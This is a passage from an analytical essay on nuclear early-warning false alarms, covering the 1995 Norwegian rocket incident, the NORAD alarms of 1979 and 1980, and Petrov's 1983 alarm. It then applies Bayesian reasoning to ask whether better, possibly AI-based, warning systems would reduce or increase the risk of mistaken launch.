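The rocket raised fears of a precursor strike, in which a high-altitude explosion blinds radar before the main attack. Slides by Postol (2022) show how X-rays and gamma rays from the explosion would strip electrons from the air 60 to 80 kilometres up, creating a layer that absorbs radar signals. Warheads behind this layer would be invisible to radar until the air recovered.

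An attacker could set off this explosion over the Norwegian or Barents Sea rather than over Russia, because the Olenegorsk radar searches for missiles near the horizon. Its beam goes out at a shallow angle and passes through the 60-to-80-kilometre layer several hundred kilometres from the antenna. Forden and colleagues found from NASA's tracking data that the rocket crossed the path missiles from the main American Minuteman fields would take to Moscow. A bomb on board could have gone off in about the right place.

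Rodkin's 2018 newspaper article contradicts this. In the passage translated in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), the military soon told Yeltsin that the missile was not approaching Russian territory and so could not blind the tracking systems. The geometry does not support that reasoning. If officers did tell him this, they were right that the rocket was harmless, but the same reasoning would have failed against a real precursor strike.

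### Predicting where it would land

Once its motors stop, a rocket above the atmosphere falls freely, and its position and velocity at one moment determine the rest of its path. The only hard part of predicting that path is measuring the velocity accurately enough.

The height of the flight gives a good estimate of the speed. Ignore air resistance and the length of the burn, and suppose that the rocket went straight up. Then the speed *v* needed to reach a height *h* is

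v = √(2gRh / (R + h))

where *g* is gravity at the ground, 9.81 metres per second squared, and *R* is the radius of the Earth, 6,371 kilometres. For *h* = 1,453 kilometres the answer is about 4.8 kilometres per second. (The school formula, √(2gh), gives 5.3, because it leaves out the weakening of gravity with height.) A rocket launched at that speed coasts for 10.8 minutes on the way up and the same on the way down, about 22 minutes in all.

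The records agree well with this. The scientists on Svalbard used a countdown sheet, included in Deehr's *SCIFER-Ground-Based Observations*, that allowed about 12 minutes from launch to apogee. The extra minute or so is the time the motors took to accelerate the rocket. The whole flight reportedly lasted 23 or 24 minutes.

The rocket also travelled north. According to the Norwegian notice, the fourth stage was expected to fall about 1,800 kilometres from Andøya. To cover that distance, the rocket needed a horizontal speed of about 1.8 kilometres per second in addition to its upward speed of 4.7. A small error in the horizontal speed matters a great deal because it persists for more than 20 minutes of flight.

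Suppose operators estimate the rocket's speed from two position readings, and the change in position between them is wrong by 5 kilometres, slightly less than the width of Olenegorsk's beam at Andøya. Since the radar faced roughly west and the rocket flew north, an error across the beam would have fallen almost exactly along the rocket's path.

| Time between the readings | Error in horizontal speed | Shift in predicted landing point |
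|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.5 km/s | about 580 km |
| 1 minute | 0.08 km/s | about 95 km |
| 3 minutes | 0.03 km/s | about 30 km |

The prediction improves even if the radar's accuracy stays the same, because the 5-kilometre error is spread over a longer stretch of flight. Real operators would do better than this, since they use many readings rather than two.

But even the worst of these predictions puts the landing point in the Arctic Ocean. Once the motors had stopped, the crew would have needed only a minute or two of tracking to see that the rocket would not hit a Russian city. Before then they could have told much less, because a rocket that is still accelerating has no fixed landing point. Each extra kilometre per second of horizontal speed would have carried this one about 1,200 kilometres farther. The Black Brant's last stage also burned out at about the height where a Trident's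 second stage does, and a Trident still has a third stage to fire, so a cautious officer would have waited to see whether another motor lit.

The rocket was fast enough to threaten Moscow, about 1,850 kilometres from Andøya. Sokolov said it could have flown 3,500 kilometres on an optimal trajectory, and the speeds above give about 3,300, which supports his estimate. The Black Brant flew almost exactly the distance to Moscow, but in another direction. It could not have carried a heavy warhead that far, but the radar had no way to measure its mass.

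A good landing prediction still did not rule out a precursor strike, because a bomb meant to blind radars would explode long before it landed. From the track alone, the crew could dismiss this possibility only by watching the rocket pass through the region where an explosion would be useful. That may explain why the alert lasted so long. Forden and colleagues cite reports that Russian leaders followed the rocket for roughly ten minutes, until it was near its apogee, and Wright also gives about ten minutes. If the crew had been worried only about where the rocket would land, they should have finished sooner.

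According to NASA, the rocket flew over the middle of Svalbard and came down on the polar ice, not near Spitsbergen as many accounts, including the Jamestown Foundation's, have it. *SCIFER-Dayside auroral signatures of magnetospheric energetic electrons* (Lorentzen, Deehr and colleagues, 1996) places two research stations on Svalbard under the apogee, so the rocket still had about half its journey to go when it passed them. The planned landing point was some 600 kilometres beyond the north coast of Spitsbergen.

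### Why the satellites did not settle it

Russia's satellites could have helped if they had watched the right places. In January 1995 the constellation was at or near full strength, so more than one satellite could usually watch the American missile fields at the same time. Podvig has reconstructed the constellation's coverage for the day of the launch.

The satellites were useful only for those fields. Podvig (1994), in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, explains that they detected a missile's exhaust by looking at the edge of the Earth, where the flame stood out against black space instead of sunlit clouds. A satellite at the top of its orbit could therefore watch only a strip about 3,000 kilometres wide. Soviet planners had chosen not to cover launches at sea, which they thought could not seriously threaten their forces without a land-based attack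 as well.

Russia's early-warning satellites would report land-based missiles perhaps 20 minutes before its radars could. If the rocket was meant to hide a strike by Minuteman missiles, those missiles should already have been in the air, but the satellites showed none. Forden and colleagues think this puzzled the Russians and helped persuade them that no attack was under way. In *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, Forden added that Yeltsin's display must have shown that no massive attack was about to appear over the horizon.

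In Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015), Postol argued that the Russians also had to assume that a blinding explosion would hide warheads launched earlier by Trident submarines in the North Atlantic. According to the 2000 article, such warheads could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after radars first detected them. Missiles from the Pacific could have arrived without warning through a gap in the radar network.

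Podvig co-wrote that article, but two years later he was less worried about the Pacific gap. The Trident C-4 missiles that could use it were not accurate enough to destroy Russian missiles in their silos, so they were an unlikely choice for a surprise attack. He also noted that the radar at Skrunda in Latvia covered the North Atlantic until 1998. In 1995, therefore, blinding the Olenegorsk radar might not have been enough to hide a Trident strike. Postol's argument is strongest for later years, after Russia had lost both Skrunda and many of its satellites.

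The gap in satellite coverage may not have been complete either. Russia had newer satellites in orbit that could look down at the ocean, including two launched in 1992 that could detect missiles fired from the Atlantic. The military did not formally accept these satellites for this task until 1996, and nobody outside Russia has shown whether anyone checked their data on 25 January.

Other radars could confirm that the object was real and refine its path, but a better track could not identify it. A satellite that detected the launch might have helped more, because it could have shown that the rocket took off from an island with a well-known research range and not from a submarine.

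### What the reconstruction cannot show

Russia has never released the radar data. The distances and the speeds needed to reach a given height come from simple physics, so a new document is unlikely to change them much. The list of what rose above the radar's horizon is also fairly reliable, although it depends on the lower edge of the beam, which outsiders have to estimate.

The claims about what happened inside the radar station are much weaker. Podvig, Postol and Forden knew which rocket had caused the alarm before they began looking for resemblances to a Trident, which made them more likely to find some. Nobody has published the same analysis of other large sounding rockets to see how many also resemble a Trident. The earlier launches from Andøya caused no publicly known alarm, but this is only weak evidence that size and speed made the difference, because Russia is unlikely to have announced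 a false alarm that its officers dismissed at once.

The 2000 article also states as fact that Yeltsin took part in assessing the alarm. Podvig now doubts that he did, but the article's account of the flight does not depend on it. The Olenegorsk station's recorded track, if it survives, would show when the rocket first appeared on the crew's screens, how accurate their early estimates of its speed were, and how long they took to predict a landing in the Arctic.

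## Other false missile alarms and what stopped them

False reports of missile attacks had occurred decades before the one at Olenegorsk. In October 1960 an American warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon and generated a false report of a missile attack, but officers soon recognised the error. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, includes the case in *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. More false warnings came during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and hardly anybody outside the military knew of them for many years.

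There is far better evidence about the alarms of 1979 to 1983. They had different causes and reached different levels of command, but the most useful comparison with 1995 is how people discovered each mistake.

### How often American officers discussed a possible attack

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command, runs missile warning for North America. Around 1980, when it received an ambiguous signal, officers at four command posts conferred by telephone. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes three levels of conference. Duty officers held a "missile display conference" to look at the data. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and commanders began to protect their forces. A "missile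 attack conference" would have added the president, but nobody had called one by October 1980.

NORAD's own figures, from an Air Force letter of February 1984, cover seven years.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
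| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Hart and Goldwater published the same numbers for 1979. Most of these conferences were not false alarms in any serious sense. Satellites compare each heat source with the known signatures of Soviet missiles, and other things on the ground and in the atmosphere look similar, so officers had to dismiss harmless detections every day. Officers met 999 times over a possible threat and escalated about one case in 170 to the next level.

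The table also leaves out the false data that computers and communications equipment sometimes produced when there was nothing for the sensors to detect. NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that this might happen two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of it before June 1980.

### A simulated attack on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. The attack was a test scenario that had got into the live warning system.

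Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained the alarm in a report for President Jimmy Carter. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded it to him in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). According to Brown, the staff at NORAD could not tell at first that the attack was not real. But within a minute, officers at the other two command posts noticed that something was wrong, because some sensors sent data to them directly as well as through NORAD. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected none of the 200 missiles. Officers held a threat assessment conference and declared the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes and says the test data was live for three.

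In the meantime, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, adds that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but he was writing within two weeks of the event and had the command's own reports.

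NORAD was testing software on its 427M computers when a simulation crossed to the operational display. NORAD never established why, and investigators tried for four months to reproduce the failure without success. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. Many accounts, including the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, blame the alarm on a technician who loaded the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, and its superiors had refused for lack of money.

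### A failed chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent integrated circuit began randomly replacing some of the zeros with the digit 2. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its officers could not see what they were sending out.

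In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown gave Carter a timetable of the worst episode, which began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June. The Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles and then, within seconds, 200. In less than two minutes the command had sent its bomber crews to start their engines. After six minutes its display showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and after twelve the Pentagon's display also began showing an attack. At one point it listed 220 missiles that had supposedly landed.

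Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that they had recognized the data as false because the sensors showed nothing, the attack did not follow a realistic pattern, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. The officers reached this view within minutes, but the conference lasted until 32 minutes after the first false display. During that time, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

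Three days later, false missiles appeared again, and bomber crews again started their engines. Brown described this as a recurrence that a new software check had failed to catch. According to the senators, NORAD was deliberately running the system in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers kept the second alarm from escalating to a threat assessment conference.

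One of the two big American alarms may have come closer to the president than the official accounts suggest. Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems showed nothing. He had not woken his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, and Kimball dates them to June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began in the early hours, the numbers rose in similar steps, and it lasted long enough for three calls. If so, Brown's claim that the duty officers knew from the beginning that it was probably false omits that their doubts had not reached Brzezinski when he was about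 to wake the president.

### Reflected sunlight, September 1983

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 is the false alarm most often said to have been stopped by a single officer. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the shift at the satellite control centre south-west of Moscow when the system reported one missile from the United States, then four more.

Petrov checked the computer readings from other satellites, and they matched, according to Chatham House. Bad weather prevented a visual check. The system gave its warning the highest grade of reliability, which made him suspicious because he did not think it could reach that grade under those conditions. There was no radar data to support the satellites. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles from one base, and he felt strongly that the Americans would not attack in this way. He put the odds at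 "50/50" and reported a false alarm.

Petrov had good reason to be sceptical. The Soviet Union had rushed the satellites into service the year before, and a dozen had already failed. He was also an engineer who had spent weeks debugging the main computer. He was on duty only because a colleague was ill.

Accounts differ on how far up the chain of command the alarm went. It may have gone automatically to the General Staff, in which case Petrov was advising superiors who could already see it. Chatham House accepts the common view that senior officials did not discuss the reported attack at the time, but says that if Petrov had confirmed it, the next step could have been the preliminary command.

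### Other sensors and sceptical officers

These cases fit the pattern Podvig reported in 2004, in which other sensors exposed the American alarm as false and sceptical operators exposed the Soviet ones. The June 1980 alarms also fit, since the first evidence American officers cited was that the sensors showed nothing.

The American and Soviet cases differ less than they seem to, because people made the judgement in both. In 1979 and 1980 the error arose after the sensors had taken their readings, so American officers could check the raw data and see no missiles. The false alarm Petrov faced arose in the satellite system itself, and the other satellites repeated it. Radar could not help him yet, because real missiles would still have been below its horizon. An American officer in his position would have needed similar scepticism.

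Podvig's memo also gives no list of the Soviet incidents behind his comparison.

### When the object was real

None of these three ways of catching a false alarm would have worked well for a misidentified object. Two lesser-known American alarms are much more like the 1995 incident, and they led to two of the four threat assessment conferences that the senators counted for 1979 and 1980.

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon put Odom into a conference call. A radar on the West Coast had reported a submarine-launched missile due to land about 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski how chilling it was to hear NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" and to wonder how to use the four or five minutes left. The radar was tracking a real object, which Hart and Goldwater identify as a spent rocket body about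 to fall out of orbit. The confidence in the equipment was justified, but it did not show whether the object was a weapon. A few weeks earlier, another radar had made much the same report, also with "high confidence", while accurately tracking a piece of falling space debris.

Under the rules, the duty officer in October should have called a higher-level conference with Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He considered it but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing with no impact.

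The following March, Soviet forces fired submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise. NORAD's computers projected that one of them could land in Alaska, Canada or the tip of Oregon. The presidential command aircraft began to taxi. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once officers could see that the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. He thought convening it had been prudent.

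In this case the sensors were right, and further tracking corrected the interpretation. The same appears to have happened in 1995. Every working sensor would have shown a large rocket climbing over the Norwegian Sea, and the absence of other missiles on the screens could help only indirectly, by showing that no larger attack was following.

Petrov's kind of doubt would have been only partly justified in 1995. An officer who distrusted the radar would have been wrong, since it was working. The argument that nobody attacks with so few missiles was also weaker, because planners feared a precursor strike by a single one. A sceptic could still have asked why the United States would attack Russia in a year when the two countries were on good terms. Podvig thought that sharing early-warning data with the Americans would probably have helped identify the rocket, though he doubted that either side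 would believe the other's data in a serious crisis.

The simplest remedy was advance information about the launch. In January 1999 Norway fired another research rocket, again after notifying Russia, and the spokesman for Russia's missile forces announced the same day that their sensors had detected it and confirmed that its path posed no threat. The Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a "Routine" Event This Time* (1999) concluded that the foreign and defence ministries were communicating better and that the warning computers could now better tell friend from foe. The spokesman's statement supports the first conclusion more than the second, because a crew that expects a rocket does not need better software to recognise it, and the announcement gave no details of the rocket's size or how the computers had classified it. The missile forces had also been embarrassed four years earlier,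 so they had good reason to publicise a success.

### Proof of safety, or luck

Brown concluded in his 1979 report that there had been mistakes, but that "the systems worked as designed" and the people involved had corrected the errors before they could do harm. Hart and Goldwater similarly denied that the United States had been close to nuclear war in June 1980. They held that the system as a whole had worked, since its human part had caught the mechanical part's errors. They considered starting the bombers' engines a sensible precaution, because aircraft on the ground have only minutes to escape and many more steps are needed before an attack. According to Podvig, the Russian military likewise insisted that its command system had stopped the 1995 alarm at the right time.

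An opinion piece in Warrior Maven, a defence news outlet, cites the senators' report to argue that claims of a near miss are "greatly exaggerated", and stresses that no missile attack conference has ever taken place. The report can support the second claim only up to October 1980.

The best-known case on the other side is *The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan. He treats the alarms as "normal accidents", failures that complex and tightly connected systems will occasionally produce however careful their operators are. Officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless individual, which in his view kept them from seeing that the design of the command system was at fault and persuaded them that the system was foolproof. According to the National Security Archive's summary, his main counterfactual is that if a false alarm had come during a Soviet missile test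 or a US-Soviet crisis, nervous officers might have launched bombers or done something worse.

The first part of that counterfactual is plausible. The Soviet exercise that alarmed NORAD in March 1980 came eleven weeks before the chip failed. If the two had coincided, the numbers on the screens would still have made no sense, but officers would have lost their simplest reason to doubt the alarm, that the sensors showed nothing.

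Sources disagree about how tense superpower relations were in November 1979. The Union of Concerned Scientists attributes part of the scepticism about the alarm to low tension, whereas the National Security Archive describes relations as already deteriorating. Either way, it was not a crisis. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. He had a point about the propaganda, but Soviet officers could have detected American aircraft taking off in response to a false alarm and read it as preparation for an attack. When journalists asked in 1980 whether that might set off a chain reaction, a defence official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

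Events after each alarm support Sagan on one point, that fixing one fault did not prevent others. In March 1980 Hartinger wrote that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition. They did prevent another test attack from reaching live screens, but a different fault then caused three false alarms in ten days. NORAD changed the message format, gave its officers a display of what they were transmitting and opened a separate test centre. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, judged in 1981 that these steps should prevent the same errors. But GAO (1985) still found incompatible computers in the warning system and a central command post without an uninterruptible power supply.

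Brown was also less sure in private than in public. In June 1980 he told Carter that the alarms "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real warning. He wanted the repairs made with "a minimum of publicity". A memo in the White House file, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published, opposed an outside study because it might start debates the government could not win about weaknesses in the command system.

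Both design and luck helped stop these false alarms. The direct lines from sensors to several command posts worked in 1979 and 1980 as their designers had hoped, which is evidence that the safeguards were effective. The random numbers of June 1980 were partly luck, because a fault that sent every command post the same plausible attack would have taken longer to expose. Petrov's presence in 1983 was also luck, though even without him several more people would have had to make a mistake before a launch.

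Neither side can settle the matter by counting false alarms. None has led to a nuclear war, but a safe system and a lucky one would both have left that record. The record is also incomplete, and it favours some kinds of story over others. The senators' report gave the October 1979 alarm a single sentence, and Odom's memo about his phone call became widely available only when the National Security Archive published it in *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that American warning failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alerts, and nobody has a reason to publicise such cases.

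The Soviet record is even thinner. The 1983 alarm stayed secret until a retired general mentioned it in his memoirs in the 1990s, and outsiders know it mainly through Petrov's interviews. An alarm that radar disproved would have produced no hero and perhaps no memoir, so the surviving record could make sceptical officers look more important than they were. Petrov told the Moscow News in 2004 that nobody had decorated him because someone would then have had to take the blame, above all the eminent scientists who had received billions to build the system.

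## What probability theory says about better warning and the risk of error

Too few false alarms are on record to estimate how often one might lead to a launch. Simple probability theory can still show how much an alarm should raise an officer's belief that an attack is under way, and when better software would make a mistaken launch less likely.

### How likely an attack is when the alarm sounds

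Imagine a country with a single warning sensor and software that interprets its data. Suppose the chance of an attack beginning in any given hour is one in a million. If an attack begins, the system raises the alarm 99 times out of 100. In an hour with no attack, it raises a false alarm one time in a thousand. These are round numbers for illustration and do not describe any real system. If the alarm sounds, how likely is it that missiles are on their way?

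Suppose an attack occurs in one hour in a million, and a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the hours without an attack. The chance that any one alarm means an attack is then about 0.1 per cent. In a billion hours there would be about 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990, and about a million false alarms. Only 990 of roughly 1,001,000 alarms would be real.

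Bayes' rule is the general form of this count:

P(attack | alarm) = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The vertical bar means "given". The base rate *p* is how often attacks happen, *d* is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack, and *f* is the chance of an alarm if there is none.

Leaving out *p* is the base-rate fallacy. According to *Man and Machine* (2013), the American radar alarm of October 1960 came in at level 5, which supposedly meant a 99.9 per cent likelihood of a missile attack. No radar can measure that likelihood, because its echoes carry no information about how often countries attack each other. People supplied *p* by reasoning that the Soviet Union was very unlikely to attack while its leader was in New York.

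Computer security has the same problem, since real intrusions are rare among huge numbers of harmless events. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors still raised false alarms on about one harmless event in a hundred, barely better than the methods of 2000.

Improvements are easier to compare using odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by *d*/*f*, which in this example is 0.99/0.001, or 990. Odds of one to a million become roughly one to a thousand.

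| Evidence | Calm: attack chance of one in a million per hour | Crisis: one in ten thousand per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% | 9% |
| One alarm from a system with a tenth of the false alarms | 1% | 50% |
| Alarms from two independent sensors | 50% | 99% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold makes an alarm about ten times as likely to be real, but in calm times it is still false 99 times out of 100. Adding a second independent sensor of the same quality helps far more, because a matching alarm from it multiplies the odds of an attack by 990 again. The chance that both sensors give a false alarm in the same hour is one in a million, about the same as the chance of an attack.

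Full independence between sensors is hard to achieve. Suppose one in a hundred false alarms has a cause that also affects the other sensor, perhaps because both feed the same computer. The chance that a double alarm is real then falls from 50 per cent to about 8 per cent. An AI system that merges satellite and radar data into one assessment could create this kind of shared fault. This is a reason to keep a separate route for each sensor's raw data, like the direct lines that showed the American alarm of 1979 was false.

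The base rate is the least reliable number in the calculation. One in a million per hour adds up to about 0.9 per cent a year, or one attack in 114 years, which seems high for a calm period. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* says such probabilities may be "fuzzy", because there is so little evidence for estimating them.

The base rate also rises in a crisis, and warning officers took this into account. Bruce Blair wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of the three justified a high-confidence assessment. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes his warning that heightened tension and one false alarm could together have convinced NORAD that an attack was under way. Bayes' rule supports using intelligence but giving it less weight than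 a good sensor. In the table, the crisis raises the odds a hundredfold, which is a generous guess, while a sensor's alarm raises them almost a thousandfold.

### When the object is real

The second sensor owes its power to the assumption that false alarms come from faults. That assumption fails for a misidentified object.

Suppose that in any given hour there is a one in ten thousand chance that somebody launches a harmless rocket that looks like a missile, which works out to about one launch a year. Each sensor detects such a rocket 99 per cent of the time, the same rate as for a missile. After one alarm, a fault is still the most likely explanation. After two, a fault is very unlikely, but a harmless rocket is still a hundred times as likely as an attack, as it was before either alarm. The chance of an attack is therefore about 1 per cent, and an officer who had learned that two alarms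 mean even odds of an attack would overestimate it fiftyfold.

Better tracking helps officers tell a harmless object from a weapon only if it provides evidence that is much more likely under one explanation than the other. According to Forden and colleagues, the Russian radars in 1995 could determine only that the rocket's altitude and speed resembled a Trident's, because their resolution was limited. A radar that could also measure the rocket's size might have distinguished it from a Trident.

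A pre-launch notification is evidence of that kind. The Norwegian notice of December 1994 covered 189 hours. If the operators had read it and trusted it, they would have put the chance of a large research rocket launching in any one of those hours at roughly one in 189, rather than one in ten thousand. In the example, that cuts the chance of an attack after two alarms from 1 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. If they had also known the exact hour of the launch, the alarm would have barely changed the chance of an attack. An attacker who knew about the notice could time a strike to coincide with the launch, so the real gain would be somewhat smaller.

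The number of missiles, the launch site and the predicted landing point are also useful, to different degrees. But even a confirmed missile may not carry a nuclear weapon. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* points out that, given American plans for fast conventional missiles, a missile's track alone does not show that a nuclear war has begun, and that the clearest evidence is what happens when the missile lands.

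### Moving the threshold

Engineers choose the score at which a threat classifier raises the alarm, and a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks.

Suppose that harmless events and missiles produce scores that follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to match the first example. Moving the threshold, with no change to the sensor or the software, gives these results:

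| Chance of a false alarm in an hour | False alarms a year | Attacks missed | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 88 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09 | 12.5% | 8% |

NORAD held six threat assessment conferences in seven years, or about 0.9 a year, which is the rate in the third row. If the assumed base rate were right, the chance of an actual attack would have been about one in a hundred even when senior officers joined the call.

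Marsh (1985) wrote in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, that nobody can make one kind of error less likely without making the other more likely. That is true of a system of fixed quality, but better software can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks by distinguishing attacks from harmless events more reliably. This is the case for AI in early warning. A claim to have cut false alarms tenfold therefore means little without the detection rate. An engineer can get the same cut from an old system by raising its alarm threshold, but the system would then miss four or five attacks in a hundred instead of one.

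Waiting for more data involves the same trade-off. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) treats the timing of a warning as a balance between the risks of a false alert and a missed one, given how much lead time the response plans need. Commanders set this balance differently for different purposes. According to the Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534 16 Missile EW and NC3*, American warning for forces in a particular region accepts possible false warnings to gain time. That is reasonable when a warning sends soldiers to a shelter, but much less so when it may lead to a nuclear launch.

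The right threshold therefore depends on how much harm a missed attack would do, which depends on launch policy. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, proposed a way to calculate both the chance of an accidental strike and the chance of being unable to respond under four policies, ranging from launch on impact to launch on warning. A country whose weapons can survive an attack loses less by missing a warning, so it can demand much stronger evidence.

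### Why a better system could be more dangerous

People may not interpret an alarm the way probability theory implies they should. Podvig's view is that operators question a system less when they trust it. This led him to an unusual conclusion in his 2004 memo, where a part headed "The Russian Early-Warning System is Broken, So Don't Fix it" argues against repairing the system.

At the time, some Americans wanted to help Russia finish a radar at Irkutsk or complete its set of satellites. Podvig thought this would most likely have made an accident more probable, because it would have added parts to an already complex system and raised the operators' confidence in it. He thought a sudden loss of warning would be dangerous, but the system's decline did not worry him much because it was gradual and the Russian military knew at each stage what its equipment could and could not do.

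His argument fits in one line:

yearly risk = false alarms that reach a leader each year × chance that the leader believes each one

Suppose that one false alarm a year reaches the leader, who has seen many of them and has a 0.1 per cent chance of believing it. The risk that the leader believes a false alarm is then one in a thousand per year. If AI removes nine out of ten false alarms, but the leader trusts the new system more and has a 2 per cent chance of believing each one that remains, the annual risk doubles to 0.1 × 0.02, or one in five hundred.

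The break-even point in this example is a belief of 1 per cent. In general, if false alarms fall by a given factor, the benefit is gone once belief has risen by the same factor.

This is more troubling because Bayes' rule justifies some rise in belief. With a tenth of the false alarms, each remaining alarm is about ten times as likely to be real. If the leader's readiness to believe an alarm also rose tenfold, to 1 per cent, the risk would not change. The new system reduces the risk only if that readiness rises less than tenfold.

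A leader who follows a strict rule, acting only when an attack is more likely than not, can do even worse. With the single sensor, this leader never acts. With two independent sensors, each very slightly better than the one in the first example, an attack would be just more likely than not if both raised an alarm. Both would raise a false alarm together only about once in 114 years, but the leader would act every time. The yearly risk of error would be close to 0.9 per cent, about nine times the risk in Podvig's case before the improvement, even though the leader had calculated the odds correctly. The leader could avoid this by requiring far better than even odds before acting, or by waiting for an explosion.

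Nobody has good measurements of how often people believe a false warning. The closest Soviet evidence is an incident from the mid-1970s that Podvig takes from Yarynich's book. A malfunction sent about thirty missile-force command centres an order to go on combat alert. One obeyed, and the others recognised the order as an error. That is a belief rate of about 3 per cent, but it comes from a single event, the message was an order and not a warning, and the centres may have consulted one another.

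The American alarms of June 1980 complicate the argument. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs them minute by minute. On 3 June, NORAD reported within about three minutes that no sensor had detected anything, but officers at the Pentagon escalated to a threat assessment conference more than twenty minutes later. On 6 June, everybody knew the system was producing errors, but the Strategic Air Command kept its crews on alert for 13 minutes after the other command posts ended their conference.

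Those officers acted because their procedures required it, whatever they believed, not because they trusted a system with a good record. Podvig concluded that people put too much weight on a display of random numbers, and asked what would happen if the display were a situation assessment from a sophisticated AI system. A call to the higher command post might not help if nobody there knew how the software had reached its assessment. Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, raised the same worry about a system that shows a president a convincing map of incoming missiles. The president could question a human analyst about the reasoning and the data, but might accept the map without question.

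### The case for fewer false alarms

Belief may rise by much less than twentyfold. Much of what makes people doubt an alarm has nothing to do with the equipment. Petrov doubted his partly because he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles, and that reasoning would have been just as good with a perfect satellite. Leaders also see few alarms, so they may not know whether the system produces one a year or one a decade. Psychologists have measured how much people defer to machines, but not how much a president would with a few minutes to decide.

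Operators who dismiss almost every warning will probably dismiss a real attack too, and the one-line formula leaves out that risk. The risk matters less to Podvig because he thinks Russia can ride out an attack and still retaliate. It would matter more to a government that believes its forces could not survive.

Fewer alarms would also let officers give each one more attention. American officers held 255 conferences on possible threats in 1983, about five a week, and could have examined each more closely if there had been a tenth as many. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) cite other scholars' argument that more accurate and timely warning could give leaders more time to consider their response.

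A formula from Barrett and colleagues gives an idea of how much time is worth. They assume that the time officers need to resolve a false alarm varies at random around an average *y*. The chance that an alarm is still unresolved when the decision time *w* runs out is then

P(unresolved) = e^(−*w*/*y*)

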